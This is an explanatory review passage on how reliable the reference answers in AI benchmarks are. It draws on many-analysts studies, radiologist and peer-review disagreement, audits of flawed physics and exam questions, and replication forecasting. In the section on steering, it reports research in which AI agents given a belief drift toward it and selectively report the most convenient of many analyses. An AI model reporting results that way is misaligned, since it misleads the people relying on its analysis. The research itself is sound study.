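The main objection to many-analysts studies is that the analysts were answering different questions. Auspurg and Brüderl (2021), in *Has the Credibility of the Social Sciences Been Credibly Destroyed?*, re-examined the football study and argued that an unclear research question was the main reason for the spread. Whether referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players could refer to the overall difference or to the difference between players who commit the same fouls, so two teams could report different results without disagreeing.

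One of Gao and Xiao's results fits this objection well. Their agents estimated how the fund's trading volume changed between 2015 and 2024. Agents that counted dollars found growth of 6.1 percent a year, and agents that counted shares found a decline of 4.6 percent. Both answers can be right, because people traded fewer shares at higher prices. This choice explained 95 percent of the variance in the estimates. The middle half of all estimates covered a range of 10.7 percentage points, but among agents that made the same choice it covered at most 0.25 points.

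On other questions, the disagreement is harder to trace to a single choice. The agents also estimated the realised spread, a measure of the cost of trading. The middle half of their estimates covered 5.3 points, and the most influential choice, how to weight the trades, explained only 14 percent of the variance.

Bertran and colleagues tried to remove the ambiguity in advance by telling AI agents exactly which quantity to estimate, in about 5,000 runs on three datasets. For the dataset on television news and political views, the estimates still ranged from negative to positive, even among runs that a separate AI auditor had approved. Part of that range came from prompts that told some agents to look for supporting evidence. But even with a clear target, the agents evidently still had to choose which control variables to include and which election years to combine.

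The random sample shows that the spread is not limited to questions picked for being contentious, but randomly chosen questions can still be vague. To reduce vagueness, Aczel and colleagues removed rhetorical words such as "dramatically", dropped papers in which they could not link any claim to a single statistical result, and gave extra instructions for the second task. Even so, only 34 percent of the estimates from that task were close to the original. But they also deliberately worded each claim in conceptual rather than statistical terms, which left analysts free to choose how to measure things. They say that ambiguity plausibly contributed to the spread, but that they could not test its role in a controlled way. A proper test would give one group a vague version of a question and a comparable group a precise version.

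So vagueness probably explains much of the variation between analysts, but not all of it. For anyone who takes reference answers from papers, this changes how to fix the problem more than how large it is. If published claims are often vague, a test question copied from an abstract will often have several right answers but only one in the answer key. Adding "in shares" would fix the question about trading volume, but no such small change would fix the one about the realised spread.

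### AI agents as analysts

AI agents can repeat the many-analysts design quickly and cheaply. Gao and Xiao's experiment took about 25 hours and cost $1,558. If agents disagreed in the same way as people, the spread of their results would be a guide to how far to trust a published number. So far, agents make many of the same choices as people, but they often use a narrower set of methods, and each model has its own tendencies.

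In the closest comparison, Huang and colleagues repeated the finance project with 158 runs of OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Because the data were confidential, the researchers gave the model only a description of them and ran its code locally. The table shows the range that contains the middle half of the estimates, in percent a year.

| Yearly change in | 164 human teams | 158 AI runs |
|---|---|---|
| Market efficiency | −6.2 to 0.5 | −2.7 to 1.6 |
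| Realised spread | −3.6 to 3.9 | −5.4 to 3.0 |
| Clients' share of trading volume | −3.5 to −2.4 | −3.7 to −3.7 |
| Clients' realised spread | −2.1 to 3.8 | −3.7 to 2.1 |
| Share of client trades made with market orders | −0.6 to 0.2 | 0.2 to 4.3 |
| Clients' relative trading revenue | −18.2 to 3.2 | −0.7 to 3.8 |

The AI range is much narrower than the human range for three questions, similar for two and wider for one. The difference is clearer in the middle 80 percent of estimates, which spanned a narrower range for the AI on five of the six questions. The model usually fitted a straight-line trend, rarely removed extreme values and almost never used daily data, while the human teams' choices varied more. Huang and colleagues call such departures from human practice "AI errors", but add that some human choices are questionable and that a departure can be an improvement.

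Gao and Xiao found similar habits. All 150 of their agents used regression to fit a trend, and none used the relative changes that 58 percent of the human finance teams had preferred, though the wording of the instructions may have encouraged this. 87 percent of the agents running Anthropic's Sonnet model measured market efficiency by autocorrelation, while every agent running its Opus model used the variance ratio. In a further check, 34 of 35 OpenAI Codex agents measured trading volume in shares, so anyone who consulted only them could have missed that there was a second valid measure.

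*Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (Cui and Alexander, 2026) finds that results vary even when the model, prompt and data stay the same, and sensibly recommends running an analysis several times. But repeated runs of one model cannot reveal a tendency that all the runs share.

In other studies, the agents' analyses varied about as much as people's, or more. Alizadeh and colleagues ran two coding agents 20 times each on the immigration data. Codex used about as many different methods as the human teams, and Claude Code tried nearly three times as many statistical models as Codex. On the football data, *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026) reports that 76 percent of the human analyses and 86 percent of the agents' analyses found that referees were biased. The agents' answers clustered around a moderate yes and a weak no, while the human answers were spread more evenly.

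For a broader comparison, Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues (2026), in *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences*, had Claude Opus 4.7 reanalyse each of the papers from SCORE five times. Human analysts had also reanalysed 82 of them. The model reached the original conclusion in 95 percent of these 82 papers, against 83 percent for the human analysts, and its average estimate was within 0.05 of the original in 40 percent, against 28 percent. Where the human analysts disagreed about a paper, the model's runs generally did too. However, the model's effect sizes were only weakly correlated with the human analysts' (0.11) and more strongly with the published ones (0.46). Holtdirk and colleagues warn that the model's closer match to the published results may not mean it was more accurate, because they told it to test the paper's claim, while the human analysts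 could choose their own approach. Such a model might be too lenient if an overseer used it to check the literature.

How fragile papers look also depends on who decides which alternatives are reasonable. In *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery* (2026), an AI checked 579 findings that it had fully reproduced from medical papers. It flagged consequential alternatives for only 55 of them, and experts who reviewed a few of these cases thought some of the alternatives were worse than the original choices. Gao and Xiao's agents found much less robustness in ten papers from a management journal. Nine of the papers had a main result that kept its direction in most of the valid analyses, but only two had one that was also significant in more than half of them. The agents often required a stricter significance test than the original authors had used, and the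 ten papers were not a random sample.

### Steering and review

People can also push AI analysts towards an answer, sometimes without asking for one. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave agents the immigration data and a short statement of belief for or against immigration. The two groups' estimates differed by 0.020 on average, which is 72 percent of the gap between human teams with opposing views. A gap remained when the researchers specified in advance which quantity to estimate, and a smaller one remained when they shuffled the data to remove any real relationship.

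Each agent tried 100 analyses over ten rounds and then reported one. In the first round, the two groups got almost the same results. The gap between the groups grew as the agents decided what to try next, and it grew again when they chose which analysis to report.

Alizadeh and colleagues got a different result with the same survey. Agents given an anti-immigration view changed their methods, but their estimates did not shift overall. The results may differ because Alizadeh and colleagues looked at all the statistical models each agent ran, whereas Miao and colleagues looked at the one it chose. A more direct instruction, to look for findings that supported the hypothesis, changed the agents' conclusions. The share of Claude Code runs that declared the hypothesis supported rose from 10 to 90 percent, although the estimates hardly moved.

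Reviewers would struggle to catch this, because someone who sees only the final report cannot tell whether it is typical of the 100 analyses or the most convenient one. In the experiment by Miao and colleagues, an AI reviewer passed 86 percent of the 160 analyses, and analyses by agents with opposing beliefs passed at similar rates. Three human experts reviewed each of 40 analyses, and a majority of the three passed 78 percent of them. The experts agreed only weakly about which analyses were sound.

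Gao and Xiao tried using review to narrow the spread of their agents' results. Written comments from other agents left the spread almost unchanged. Showing the agents the five top-rated reports had a much larger effect, but mostly because the agents copied them. For trading volume, 87 percent of the agents that had counted dollars switched to shares, while 68 percent of those that had counted shares switched to dollars.

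Miao and colleagues instead suggest having agents map the range of plausible analyses and then report how extreme a given result is within that range. By this measure, 13.5 percent of the human analyses of the immigration data fell in the most extreme 5 percent, which could be a sign of selective reporting. But if agents try fewer kinds of analysis than people do, a human result may look extreme only because no agent used the same method.

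## How much do experts disagree, and how often are their reference answers wrong?

The reference answers in many hard tests come from individual experts rather than published papers. Experts often disagree when they judge the same case separately, even in routine work, and the answers they write for tests contain many mistakes. When physicists audited six physics tests in 2026, they found flaws in at least 13 percent of the questions on every test, and in 60 percent on the worst one. Flaws at that rate often don't change how AI models rank, but they do when some models make the same mistakes as the answer writers.

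### Doctors reading the same images

*The Illusion of Human AI Parity Under Uncertainty* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used 500 chest x-rays from CheXpert, a public dataset. Five radiologists had separately checked each x-ray for 12 findings, such as an enlarged heart, and their majority answer served as the reference. Three more radiologists then read the same x-rays. They matched the reference 95 percent of the time when the first five had all agreed, but only 63 percent of the time when the five had split three to two, compared with 50 percent expected from random guessing.

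The newcomers could have been careful and still scored this low. If 60 percent of radiologists would give the majority answer, a new radiologist has a 60 percent chance of giving it. The chance of that radiologist matching the majority on at least 80 of 100 such images is about 1 in 60,000. Splits this close are common for some findings. The five radiologists were unanimous about an enlarged heart on only 162 of the 500 x-rays, and split three to two on 142.

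A weak AI can look like an expert when it is tested on cases that experts disagree about. In spotting medical devices such as tubes on x-rays, Google's Gemini 3 was right 72 percent of the time when the panel was unanimous, against 98 percent for the radiologists. When the panel was split, the gap shrank to 5 points (62 against 67 percent). Elangovan and colleagues therefore recommend reporting a model's score separately for each level of expert agreement. Even unanimous answers can be wrong, because radiologists with the same training can make the same mistake.

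Raw agreement is also misleading when one answer is much more common than the other. Elangovan and colleagues reanalysed about 201,000 breast-cancer screenings from Germany, each read by two doctors working independently. The doctors agreed on 92 percent. But they called only about 6.6 percent of the images suspicious, so two doctors who gave out that label at random would still agree 0.066² + 0.934², or about 88 percent, of the time. Chance-corrected agreement measures how much of the remaining room the doctors filled:

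(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Chance-corrected agreement is 1 when doctors agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more often than chance. Here it is about 0.36. Roughly 21,000 screenings looked suspicious to at least one doctor, but only a quarter of those looked suspicious to both.

Pooling more opinions helps only if the individual opinions contain some signal. *Are Ground Truth Labels Reproducible?* relabelled nine highly cited datasets with new raters. For three of the datasets, the majority votes had zero reliability because the raters agreed no more than chance would predict. In a small pilot, using better-qualified raters improved reliability, which majority voting had failed to do.

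### Two committees reading the same papers

Peer reviewers decide what enters the scientific literature, and the machine-learning conference NeurIPS has twice tested how consistent they are. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) describes the 2014 test, in which the organisers randomly divided the reviewers between two committees and sent about 170 of the 1,678 submissions to both. Each of these papers had at least three reviewers from each committee. The committees disagreed about whether to accept 43 of 166 papers, or 26 percent.

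The conference repeated the experiment in 2021, and *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023) reports that the committees disagreed on 23.0 percent of the papers. The acceptance rate was 22.7 percent, so committees picking papers at random would have disagreed on 2 × 0.227 × 0.773, or 35 percent. That makes the chance-corrected agreement about 0.35, almost the same as for the doctors. These rates imply that each committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. The committees agreed even less about which papers were best. If the conference had accepted only the papers chosen for talks, one committee would have accepted 29 and the other 25, with 3 in common.

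This probably exaggerates how much experts disagree about facts, because a committee with limited space has to judge importance as well as correctness and may reject a paper it considers sound. Still, a paper's acceptance is fairly weak evidence that a second group of equally qualified reviewers would have approved of it.

### How a hard exam collects wrong answers

Test questions usually get less scrutiny than papers, and the way developers build hard tests can make their reference answers less reliable. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and outside contributors (2026) explain how they made Humanity's Last Exam in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. Nearly 1,000 experts wrote questions, competing for $500,000 in prizes. The organisers first tried each question on several leading models and kept it only if the models failed. More than 70,000 attempts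 yielded about 13,000 questions, which reviewers with graduate degrees then helped cut to the 2,500 in the public exam.

A wrong reference answer helps a question pass this filter, because a model that answers correctly will appear to have failed. If the 70,000 attempts were all separate questions, 5 percent had wrong reference answers, and all of those passed, the flawed questions would make up 3,500 of the 13,000 that passed, or 27 percent. Reviewers would then have to catch them, but The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check its accuracy in full.

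### The audit of six physics tests

The most detailed evidence on physics comes from the Yale-led audit that Ansari and colleagues published in September 2026, which also found the faulty star problem. They gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol six tests. Three (PHYBench, PRISM-Physics and UGPhysics) consist of exercises and exam-style problems. Experts wrote original questions for the other three, which are the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, CritPt (current research areas) and CMT-Benchmark (the theory of condensed matter, such as solids and liquids).

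On PHYBench, Humanity's Last Exam, PRISM-Physics and UGPhysics, physics PhD students reviewed every question that the model had failed. The model had up to five attempts at each question on the first two tests and one on the other two. The reviewers attributed each failure to the model, to grading software that had rejected a correct answer, or to a defective question or reference answer. On CritPt and CMT-Benchmark, specialists reviewed questions whether or not the model had failed them, and repaired the defective ones where they could.

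| Test | Questions | Reviewed | Test at fault | Grader at fault | Model at fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam, physics | 202 | 98 | 86 | 4 | 8 |
| PHYBench | 100 | 56 | 13 | 40 | 3 |
| PRISM-Physics | 100 | 74 | 26 | 48 | 0 |
| UGPhysics | 100 | 22 | 18 | 3 | 1 |
| CritPt | 70 | 56 | 21 | unknown | 5 |
| CMT-Benchmark | 50 | 50 | 30 | unknown | 2 |

In the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, 86 of a model's 98 apparent failures came from flawed questions or reference answers, and only 8 came from the model's own errors. Of all 50 condensed matter questions, 30 were flawed.

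Many of the faults are obvious once someone points them out. One PRISM-Physics question asks how long an electron takes to reach a detector, but gives neither its speed nor the distance. PHYBench's grading software gave a model no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the reference answer was the same quantity written as √6P/18.

Other flaws take a specialist to spot. One CritPt question is to find the lowest energy of a small piece of the Kitaev honeycomb model, a theoretical magnet with atoms at the corners of hexagons. Physicists commonly write an atom's spin in two ways, one half the other. The energy depends on products of neighbouring spins, so it differs by a factor of four between the two conventions.

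| | Before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|
| Given | The three coupling strengths all equal 1 | The same, plus the energy formula H = −Σσˣσˣ − Σσʸσʸ − Σσᶻσᶻ, where each σ is a Pauli matrix (the larger of the two conventions) |
| Asked for | The lowest energy, to three decimal places | The same |
| Defensible answers | Two | One |

Sometimes repairing a question also changed its reference answer. A question on another magnetic model listed four statements. The reference answer was a and c, while GPT-5.6-Sol chose a and b. After an expert added the missing assumptions, the correct answer was a, b and c, and GPT-5.6-Sol gave that answer.

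### What the counts leave out

On four of the tests, nobody checked the questions that the model had passed. Some of those may also be flawed, so the 86 bad questions found in Humanity's Last Exam (43 percent of the 202) are a minimum. The reviewers also blamed the test whenever a question was defective, whatever the model had answered, so the model wasn't necessarily right on all 86.

We should also expect flawed questions to make up a large share of a strong model's failures, because a better model fails fewer of the sound questions. Suppose that 20 of 100 questions are flawed and that every model fails those. A model that answers half of the sound questions correctly fails another 40, so flawed questions account for a third of its failures. A model that answers 95 percent of them correctly fails only another 4, so flawed questions account for 83 percent.

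A corrected score is only as trustworthy as the decision about which questions to drop. GPT-5.6-Sol's score on the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam rose from 47.3 to 78.7 percent after Ansari and colleagues dropped the flawed questions. But removing 86 questions on which a model scored nothing would raise its score from 47.3 to 82 percent, whether or not the questions were flawed. The reviewers saw only the questions this model got wrong, so flawed questions that only other models got wrong stayed in the test.

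CMT-Benchmark offers a cleaner comparison because the specialists repaired 29 of the 30 flawed questions instead of dropping them, and the same grader marked the answers before and after the repairs. The score still rose from 61.0 to 87.2 percent.

### The auditors are experts too

Two of the PhD students independently judged 196 of the failures on the four tests that the students reviewed. They gave the same cause for 140 (71 percent), and a third review settled the rest. Chance-corrected agreement was about 0.46, assuming the final verdicts fairly reflect how often reviewers blamed each cause. That is higher than the agreement among the doctors or the conference committees, but every reviewer saw a preliminary review written by an AI. If that review swayed them, the figure overstates how much they would have agreed on their own.

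In 34 of the 56 disagreements, one reviewer blamed the test and the other blamed the grader, so these matter little for judging the model. The reviewers disagreed about whether the model was at fault in only 22 of the 196 cases, or 11 percent. If the auditors made errors at that rate, the 86 could change somewhat, but most of those cases would still not be failures by the model.

Ansari and colleagues note that Anthropic also audited CritPt separately and obtained expert corrections to 31 of the problem statements.

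The Yale audit had no control group. Experts who know that a strong model failed a question may go looking for something wrong with it. Ye, Chandran Suja and colleagues (2026), in *BioEVAL*, avoided this problem in a bioengineering test written by 22 research groups. They took the 20 multiple-choice questions that the fewest of 21 models had answered correctly and shuffled them together with 20 that every model had answered correctly. Seventeen experts reviewed the list and wanted to revise or remove 16 of the 20 hard questions and 5 of the 20 easy ones.

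The difference is far larger than chance would produce, so failure by many models is evidence of a bad question. But the experts also found fault with a quarter of the questions that every model got "right". Some of the faults an audit finds must therefore reflect reviewers' ordinary pickiness, and an audit that looks only at failures will miss some flawed questions.

### Other audits of the same exam

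In 2025, FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for science, checked the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. The Decoder reports that about 29 percent had answers that were wrong or misleading according to the published literature. Scale AI, one of the exam's makers, later did its own check and put the rate at 18 percent. FutureHouse trusted published papers over the exam's answers, but single papers often fail to replicate, so some of the answers it rejected may be right.

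In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam. Outside experts judged each question, several AI models tried it eight times, and in-house experts made the decision. They passed 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Some revisions changed only the worked solution or the formatting, so not all of the 1,143 revised questions had wrong reference answers.

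The models' scores allow a better estimate of how many revisions mattered. Seven models gained 30 to 40 points on the text-only questions whose wording or reference answer had changed, and 8 to 12 points across all the text-only questions. If their scores on the unchanged questions stayed the same, the changed questions must make up about a quarter of the text-only questions.

The auditors' expertise seems to affect the results considerably. Among the physics questions that did not pass at once, Zhai and colleagues left the validity of about two thirds undecided. The Yale audit's reviewers, who included specialists in many subfields, reached a verdict on every question they reviewed. They may have known more, or they may have been more willing to commit to a verdict.

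### Finding bad questions from models' answers

Expert time is expensive, so some researchers use the models' own answers to decide which questions to check. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, start from the assumption that a test measures a single ability. A model with ability θ then answers a question of difficulty z correctly with probability

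1 / (1 + exp(z − θ)).

On every question, a model's probability of answering correctly rises with its ability, so models that get one question right should also be more likely to get any other question right. If strong models keep missing a question that weak ones answer "correctly", that question's correlation with the others turns negative, and an expert should check the question.

Experts reviewed the 50 questions that the method ranked most suspicious on each of nine tests. On the test where it did best, 84 percent of those questions were flawed. On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, it helped find 16 bad questions that an earlier manual revision had missed. The method works less well when the models are few or similar, and Truong and colleagues recommend using 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations. It also can't detect a flawed question that every model misses, because the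 models' results on that question don't vary and so can't be correlated with anything.

*From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) tested twelve models on 3,076 medical questions. On 107 of them, no model's answer matched the key, and on 94 of those, at least eight models chose the same answer. For example, one question asks whether the Barthel index, a scale of everyday functioning, is an adequate measure of stroke outcomes on its own. The key's answer is yes, and all twelve models answered no.

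A newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, classified the answer key as wrong, outdated or ambiguous for 65 of the 107, but no independent clinician has confirmed this. Nananukul and Kejriwal point out that models trained on overlapping web text can make the same mistake. Agreement among models is therefore a good reason to consult a specialist, but not enough to change the key.

### What wrong reference answers do to scores

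Suppose that a fraction e of the reference answers on a test with two options per question is wrong, at random. A model with true accuracy a gets credit when it and the reference answer are both right, which happens with probability a(1 − e). It also gets credit when both are wrong, because with only two options two wrong answers must match. That happens with probability (1 − a)e. Its expected score is

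a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e = (1 − 2e)a + e.

If 20 percent of the reference answers are wrong (e = 0.2), then on questions with two possible answers, a model with a true accuracy of 95 percent scores 77 and one with 80 percent scores 68. The better model still scores higher on average, as it would for any e below one half, but the gap shrinks from 15 points to 9. If the two models' mistakes are unrelated, it takes about three times as many questions to be equally sure which is better. On open-ended questions, where two wrong answers rarely match, the scores would be about 76 and 64.

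The result is very different if the wrong answers follow a pattern that a model can share. Let a now be the model's accuracy on the questions with correct reference answers, and let c be the fraction of the wrong reference answers that it reproduces. Its score is then

(1 − e)a + ec.

If e is 0.2, meaning that 20 percent of the reference answers are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly scores 80 out of 100. A model that matches every reference answer, including the wrong ones, scores 100. A model that copies all the errors but gets only 80 percent of the other questions right scores 84, which beats the 76 scored by a model that gets 95 percent of them right and copies no errors. Adding more questions of the same kind would not correct this ranking.

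In practice, repairing a test has mostly left the ranking of models unchanged. The seven models that Zhai and colleagues compared finished in the same order on the repaired exam. Nananukul and Kejriwal removed 125 doubtful medical questions without changing the order of their twelve models. In the Yale audit, GPT-5.6-Sol, Anthropic's Fable 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro kept their order on all three expert-written tests.

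The exceptions are cases where the models' scores were close or the errors affected some models more than others. On PHYBench, GPT-5.6-Sol rose from last of the three models to first. Most of its failures had come from software that rejected the way it wrote its formulas. On GSM8K, where many models score close to 100 percent, Truong and colleagues report that about 5 percent of the questions were invalid. After other researchers revised the test, DeepSeek-R1 moved from third from the bottom to second from the top.

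## Can anyone tell in advance which findings will fail?

About half of published social-science findings fail when someone tests them on new data. Overseers could still take good reference answers for their tests from this literature if they knew which findings to trust. Experts have predicted which findings will replicate with about 70 percent accuracy, compared with roughly 55 percent for always predicting success. Automated methods have done worse than experts, and their recent improvement only partly carried over to a new field.

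### Forecasts by people

SCORE was a project to find a cheaper substitute for replication. According to The New York Times (2026), Adam Russell, who conceived the project at DARPA, envisioned a kind of credit score for science. Two teams gathered human forecasts for 3,000 papers.

The repliCATS project, led from the University of Melbourne, used structured group deliberation. According to its *Resources for repliCATS participants*, participants first read a paper alone, rate several aspects of its main claim's credibility and write down their reasons. They then discuss the claim as a group and give their estimates, which the researchers combine mathematically. Because everyone forms a view before the discussion, one confident person is less likely to lead the whole group into the same mistake.

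The other team, Replication Markets, used surveys and prediction markets. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay, say, $1 if a finding replicates and nothing if it doesn't. Someone who thinks the chance is 70 percent expects to profit by buying at any price below 70 cents, and each purchase pushes the price up. The final price is the crowd's estimate of the probability.

Mody and colleagues compared both sets of forecasts with 37 high-powered replications in *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science* (2026). Across a range of metrics, the markets were right a median of 73 percent of the time and repliCATS 68 percent. Their best results were 76 and 78 percent, or 28 and 29 of the 37, and the lowest repliCATS figure was 59 percent. Since 55 percent of all the claims in SCORE replicated, the medians were perhaps 13 to 18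 points better than predicting that every claim would replicate.

With only 37 claims, a measured accuracy of 73 percent is compatible with a true accuracy from about 57 to 85 percent. The New York Times reports that the experts were right about three quarters of the time in a larger sample of 132 replications, which would narrow the range to about 67 to 82 percent.

The experts may also know more than these figures suggest, because a replication can fail even when the claim is true. For example, SCORE's results are consistent with 69 percent of claims being true and replications detecting 70 percent of the true ones. In that case, someone who knew which claims were true would predict only about 79 percent of the replications correctly.

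A smaller project gave a weaker result. Students at the University of Hong Kong repeated 28 experiments from well-known papers in social psychology and decision-making, and researchers traded on the outcomes with $50 each. Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues (2026), in *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes*, report that prices implied a replication rate of 70 percent, while 57 percent (16 of 28) actually replicated. The markets predicted 18 of the 28 outcomes correctly, and predicting success every time would have got 16 right. Prices barely correlated with outcomes in the first batch of 12 experiments (0.08) and correlated fairly strongly in the second batch of 16 (0.56), but the difference could easily be due to chance.

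The optimism is probably real, even though 28 experiments are too few to establish it. In pooled data from earlier markets, traders overestimated the replication rate by 14 percentage points. Adding more traders would not correct a systematic error like this, but an overseer who knows about it can lower the forecasts.

### What the forecasters know

Much of the experts' skill may come from judging how plausible a finding sounds and how strong the original evidence was, neither of which requires much expertise. In *Laypeople Can Predict Which Social-Science Studies Will Be Replicated Successfully*, 233 people without a psychology PhD predicted whether 27 prominent findings would replicate. They were right 59 percent of the time, and 67 percent when the researchers also told them how strong the original evidence was.

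The strength of the original evidence, as measured by the p-value, also helps predict which findings will replicate. Chandrashekar and colleagues cite pooled data from earlier prediction markets, in which 74 percent of findings with an original p-value below 0.005 replicated, compared with 28 percent of significant findings with a higher p-value. Market prices predicted the outcomes somewhat better than this rule did (a correlation of 0.58 against 0.46), but anyone can apply the rule using only the original p-value, so any more elaborate forecasting method should have to beat it.

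### SCORE's automated systems

Early attempts to automate the forecasts looked promising. Altmejd, Dreber and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting the replicability of social science lab experiments*, trained statistical models on four replication projects and reached 70 percent accuracy. In 2022 Penn State's Institute for Computational and Data Sciences described a market of software traders that was about 90 percent accurate but scored only 68 of 192 papers. A filter that scores only some papers could still be useful, since an overseer who needs 100 reliable findings doesn't need every paper scored.

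The results did not hold up in SCORE, where three teams built automated systems. One team used a market of software traders, and the others used information such as features of the paper and the structure of its arguments. Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues (2026) found in *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability* that none of the systems distinguished claims that replicated from claims that didn't.

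The teams designed the systems to predict the experts' assessments, and the systems reproduced the general spread of the experts' scores moderately well, but they missed whatever made those scores informative. An AI can therefore resemble its anchor in aggregate without being as accurate, and a developer who checks only the resemblance would not notice.

### How to score a forecast

The Center for Open Science, which coordinated SCORE's replications, then ran a competition for outside teams called the Predicting Replicability Challenge. Teams gave each claim a probability of replicating, and the organisers graded them by the Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, where a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.8 scores 0.04 if the finding replicates and 0.64 if it fails. Someone who knows nothing can score exactly 0.25 by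 always answering 0.5, while random numbers between 0 and 1 would score about 0.33.

The score has three parts:

Brier score = uncertainty − resolution + calibration error.

Uncertainty is r(1 − r), where r is the share of claims that replicated. It is highest, at 0.25, when half of them do, and the forecaster has no control over it. The other two parts require grouping the claims by forecast. Resolution is the average squared distance between each group's replication rate and the overall rate, so it is higher when the forecasts separate claims that replicate from claims that don't. Calibration error is the average squared distance between each group's forecast and its actual replication rate.

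Suppose a forecaster judges ten claims:

| Forecast | Claims | Replicated | Replication rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5 | 4 | 0.8 |
| 0.3 | 5 | 1 | 0.2 |

Half of the claims replicated, so uncertainty is 0.25. Each group's replication rate differs from the overall rate by 0.3, which gives a resolution of 0.3² = 0.09. Both forecasts are 0.1 too high, which gives a calibration error of 0.1² = 0.01. The Brier score is 0.25 − 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.17.

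### Three rounds of the Challenge

In round one, each team received details of the paper, the text of the claim and, where available, its effect size and p-value. The Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge* (2025) reports that every team beat random numbers but none beat a constant forecast of 0.5. The organisers then released the outcomes for teams to train on in round two. The table counts only each team's best set of forecasts, which slightly overstates the teams' performance because nobody could have known beforehand which set would be best.

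| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams | 10 | 15 | 15 |
| Claims scored | 132 | 130 | 41 |
| Claims that replicated | 52% | 55% | 46% |
| Teams that beat 0.25 | 0 | 15 | 8 |
| Gap in replication rate between the top-rated and bottom-rated fifths of claims | 4 points | 45 points | 32 points |

Predictions were clearly better in round two, when about 78 percent of the top-rated fifth replicated, against 33 percent of the bottom-rated fifth. A test-maker who used only the top fifth would cut the share of unreliable reference answers from 45 to 22 percent but would discard four fifths of the literature. The gain was smaller on the yes-or-no question. A paper on the first two rounds, also called *Predicting Replicability Challenge*, reports that median accuracy rose from 51 to 63 percent. Predicting success every time would have been right for 55 percent of the claims.

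After round two, the Center for Open Science said that automated forecasts would need to score consistently below 0.20 to be workable as an aid in evaluating research. A perfectly calibrated forecaster could reach 0.20 by splitting the claims into two equal groups, one replicating 72 percent of the time and the other 28 percent. The p-value rule did about that well on the older data (74 and 28 percent). The teams had p-values for many round-one claims but still learned almost nothing useful, so either the rule works less well on SCORE's broader set of papers or the teams used it badly.

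Forecasts were worse in round three, which the Center for Open Science attributes more to calibration than to resolution. The claims that teams were most confident about replicated much less often than forecast. Teams may have expected too high a rate because more than half of the claims replicated in the two earlier rounds, compared with 46 percent in round three. This can't explain much by itself, since forecasts that are uniformly 10 percentage points too high add only 0.1², or 0.01, to the score.

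The change of field may matter more. The first two rounds used claims from SCORE, and the third used claims from a separate project on health behaviour. If some of what the teams learned was peculiar to SCORE's papers, it would have been useless or misleading in the new field.

Or they may have been unlucky. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who gives every claim either 0.3 or 0.7 has an expected score of 0.21. That forecaster would score above 0.25 about 8 percent of the time on 41 claims, but less than 1 percent of the time on 130. Every team faced the same 41 claims, so a few surprising outcomes could have worsened many teams' scores at once.

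The data can't separate these explanations. But an overseer would mostly want such a filter in fields with few replications, and round three comes closest to that situation. Until a larger test in a new field goes well, it seems safer to assume that the skill transfers only partly.

### Mixed markets of people and machines

If people and machines notice different things, combining them might work better than either alone. In April 2023, Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues had 97 researchers trade alongside software agents in markets on 30 claims from SCORE (*Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability*, 2026). The agents, which were not language models, each represented one past replication and bet on new papers that resembled it, judging by 41 features such as statistical evidence and where the paper appeared.

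Chakravorti and colleagues conclude that the mixed markets mostly matched or beat the markets with agents alone. The average gap between price and outcome was slightly smaller in the mixed markets, at 0.45 against 0.47. But the agents alone predicted that all 30 claims would replicate, at prices between 0.61 and 0.76, and were right about 17, while the mixed markets were right about 16. Converting the published prices to Brier scores gives 0.246 for the mixed markets and 0.249 for the agents alone, about the same as the 0.25 from answering 0.5 every time. On the 15 claims that also had a market for people only, the people scored 0.244. None of the three kinds of market showed much skill, so the experiment is little help in judging whether combining people and agents improves predictions.

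### Current language models

The best recent evidence on language models comes from a related task, predicting what a new study will find. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave models without internet access the registered plans of economics studies and asked them to forecast the size of each effect. Nearly all the studies were randomised trials, and their results came out after the models' training data ended.

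The newest model, GPT-6 Astra, made 862 forecasts for 21 papers. Its median error was 0.053 standard deviations, small next to a typical published effect in social science. Its average squared error was 0.021, compared with 0.035 for predicting the mean effect from the other papers and 0.040 for predicting no effect.

The models also gave a range for each result that was meant to contain it 80 percent of the time. For five of the six models, 75 to 83 percent of the results fell within their ranges, and errors tended to be larger where the range was wider. These models' ranges were therefore a fair guide to when their predictions were likely to be wrong, which the Challenge teams lacked in round one.

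A model can predict a study's result without predicting whether it will hold up. If economists routinely exaggerated some effect, a model that had learned to expect the exaggeration would score well. Registered randomised trials leave less room for exaggeration, but Vivalt notes that studies with detailed plans may also be the easiest to forecast. An overseer could use such forecasts to flag published results that fall far outside the range a model predicts, and the laypeople's success suggests that implausible findings do fail more often. Vivalt did not test this use, and such a filter would also discard surprising findings that are true.

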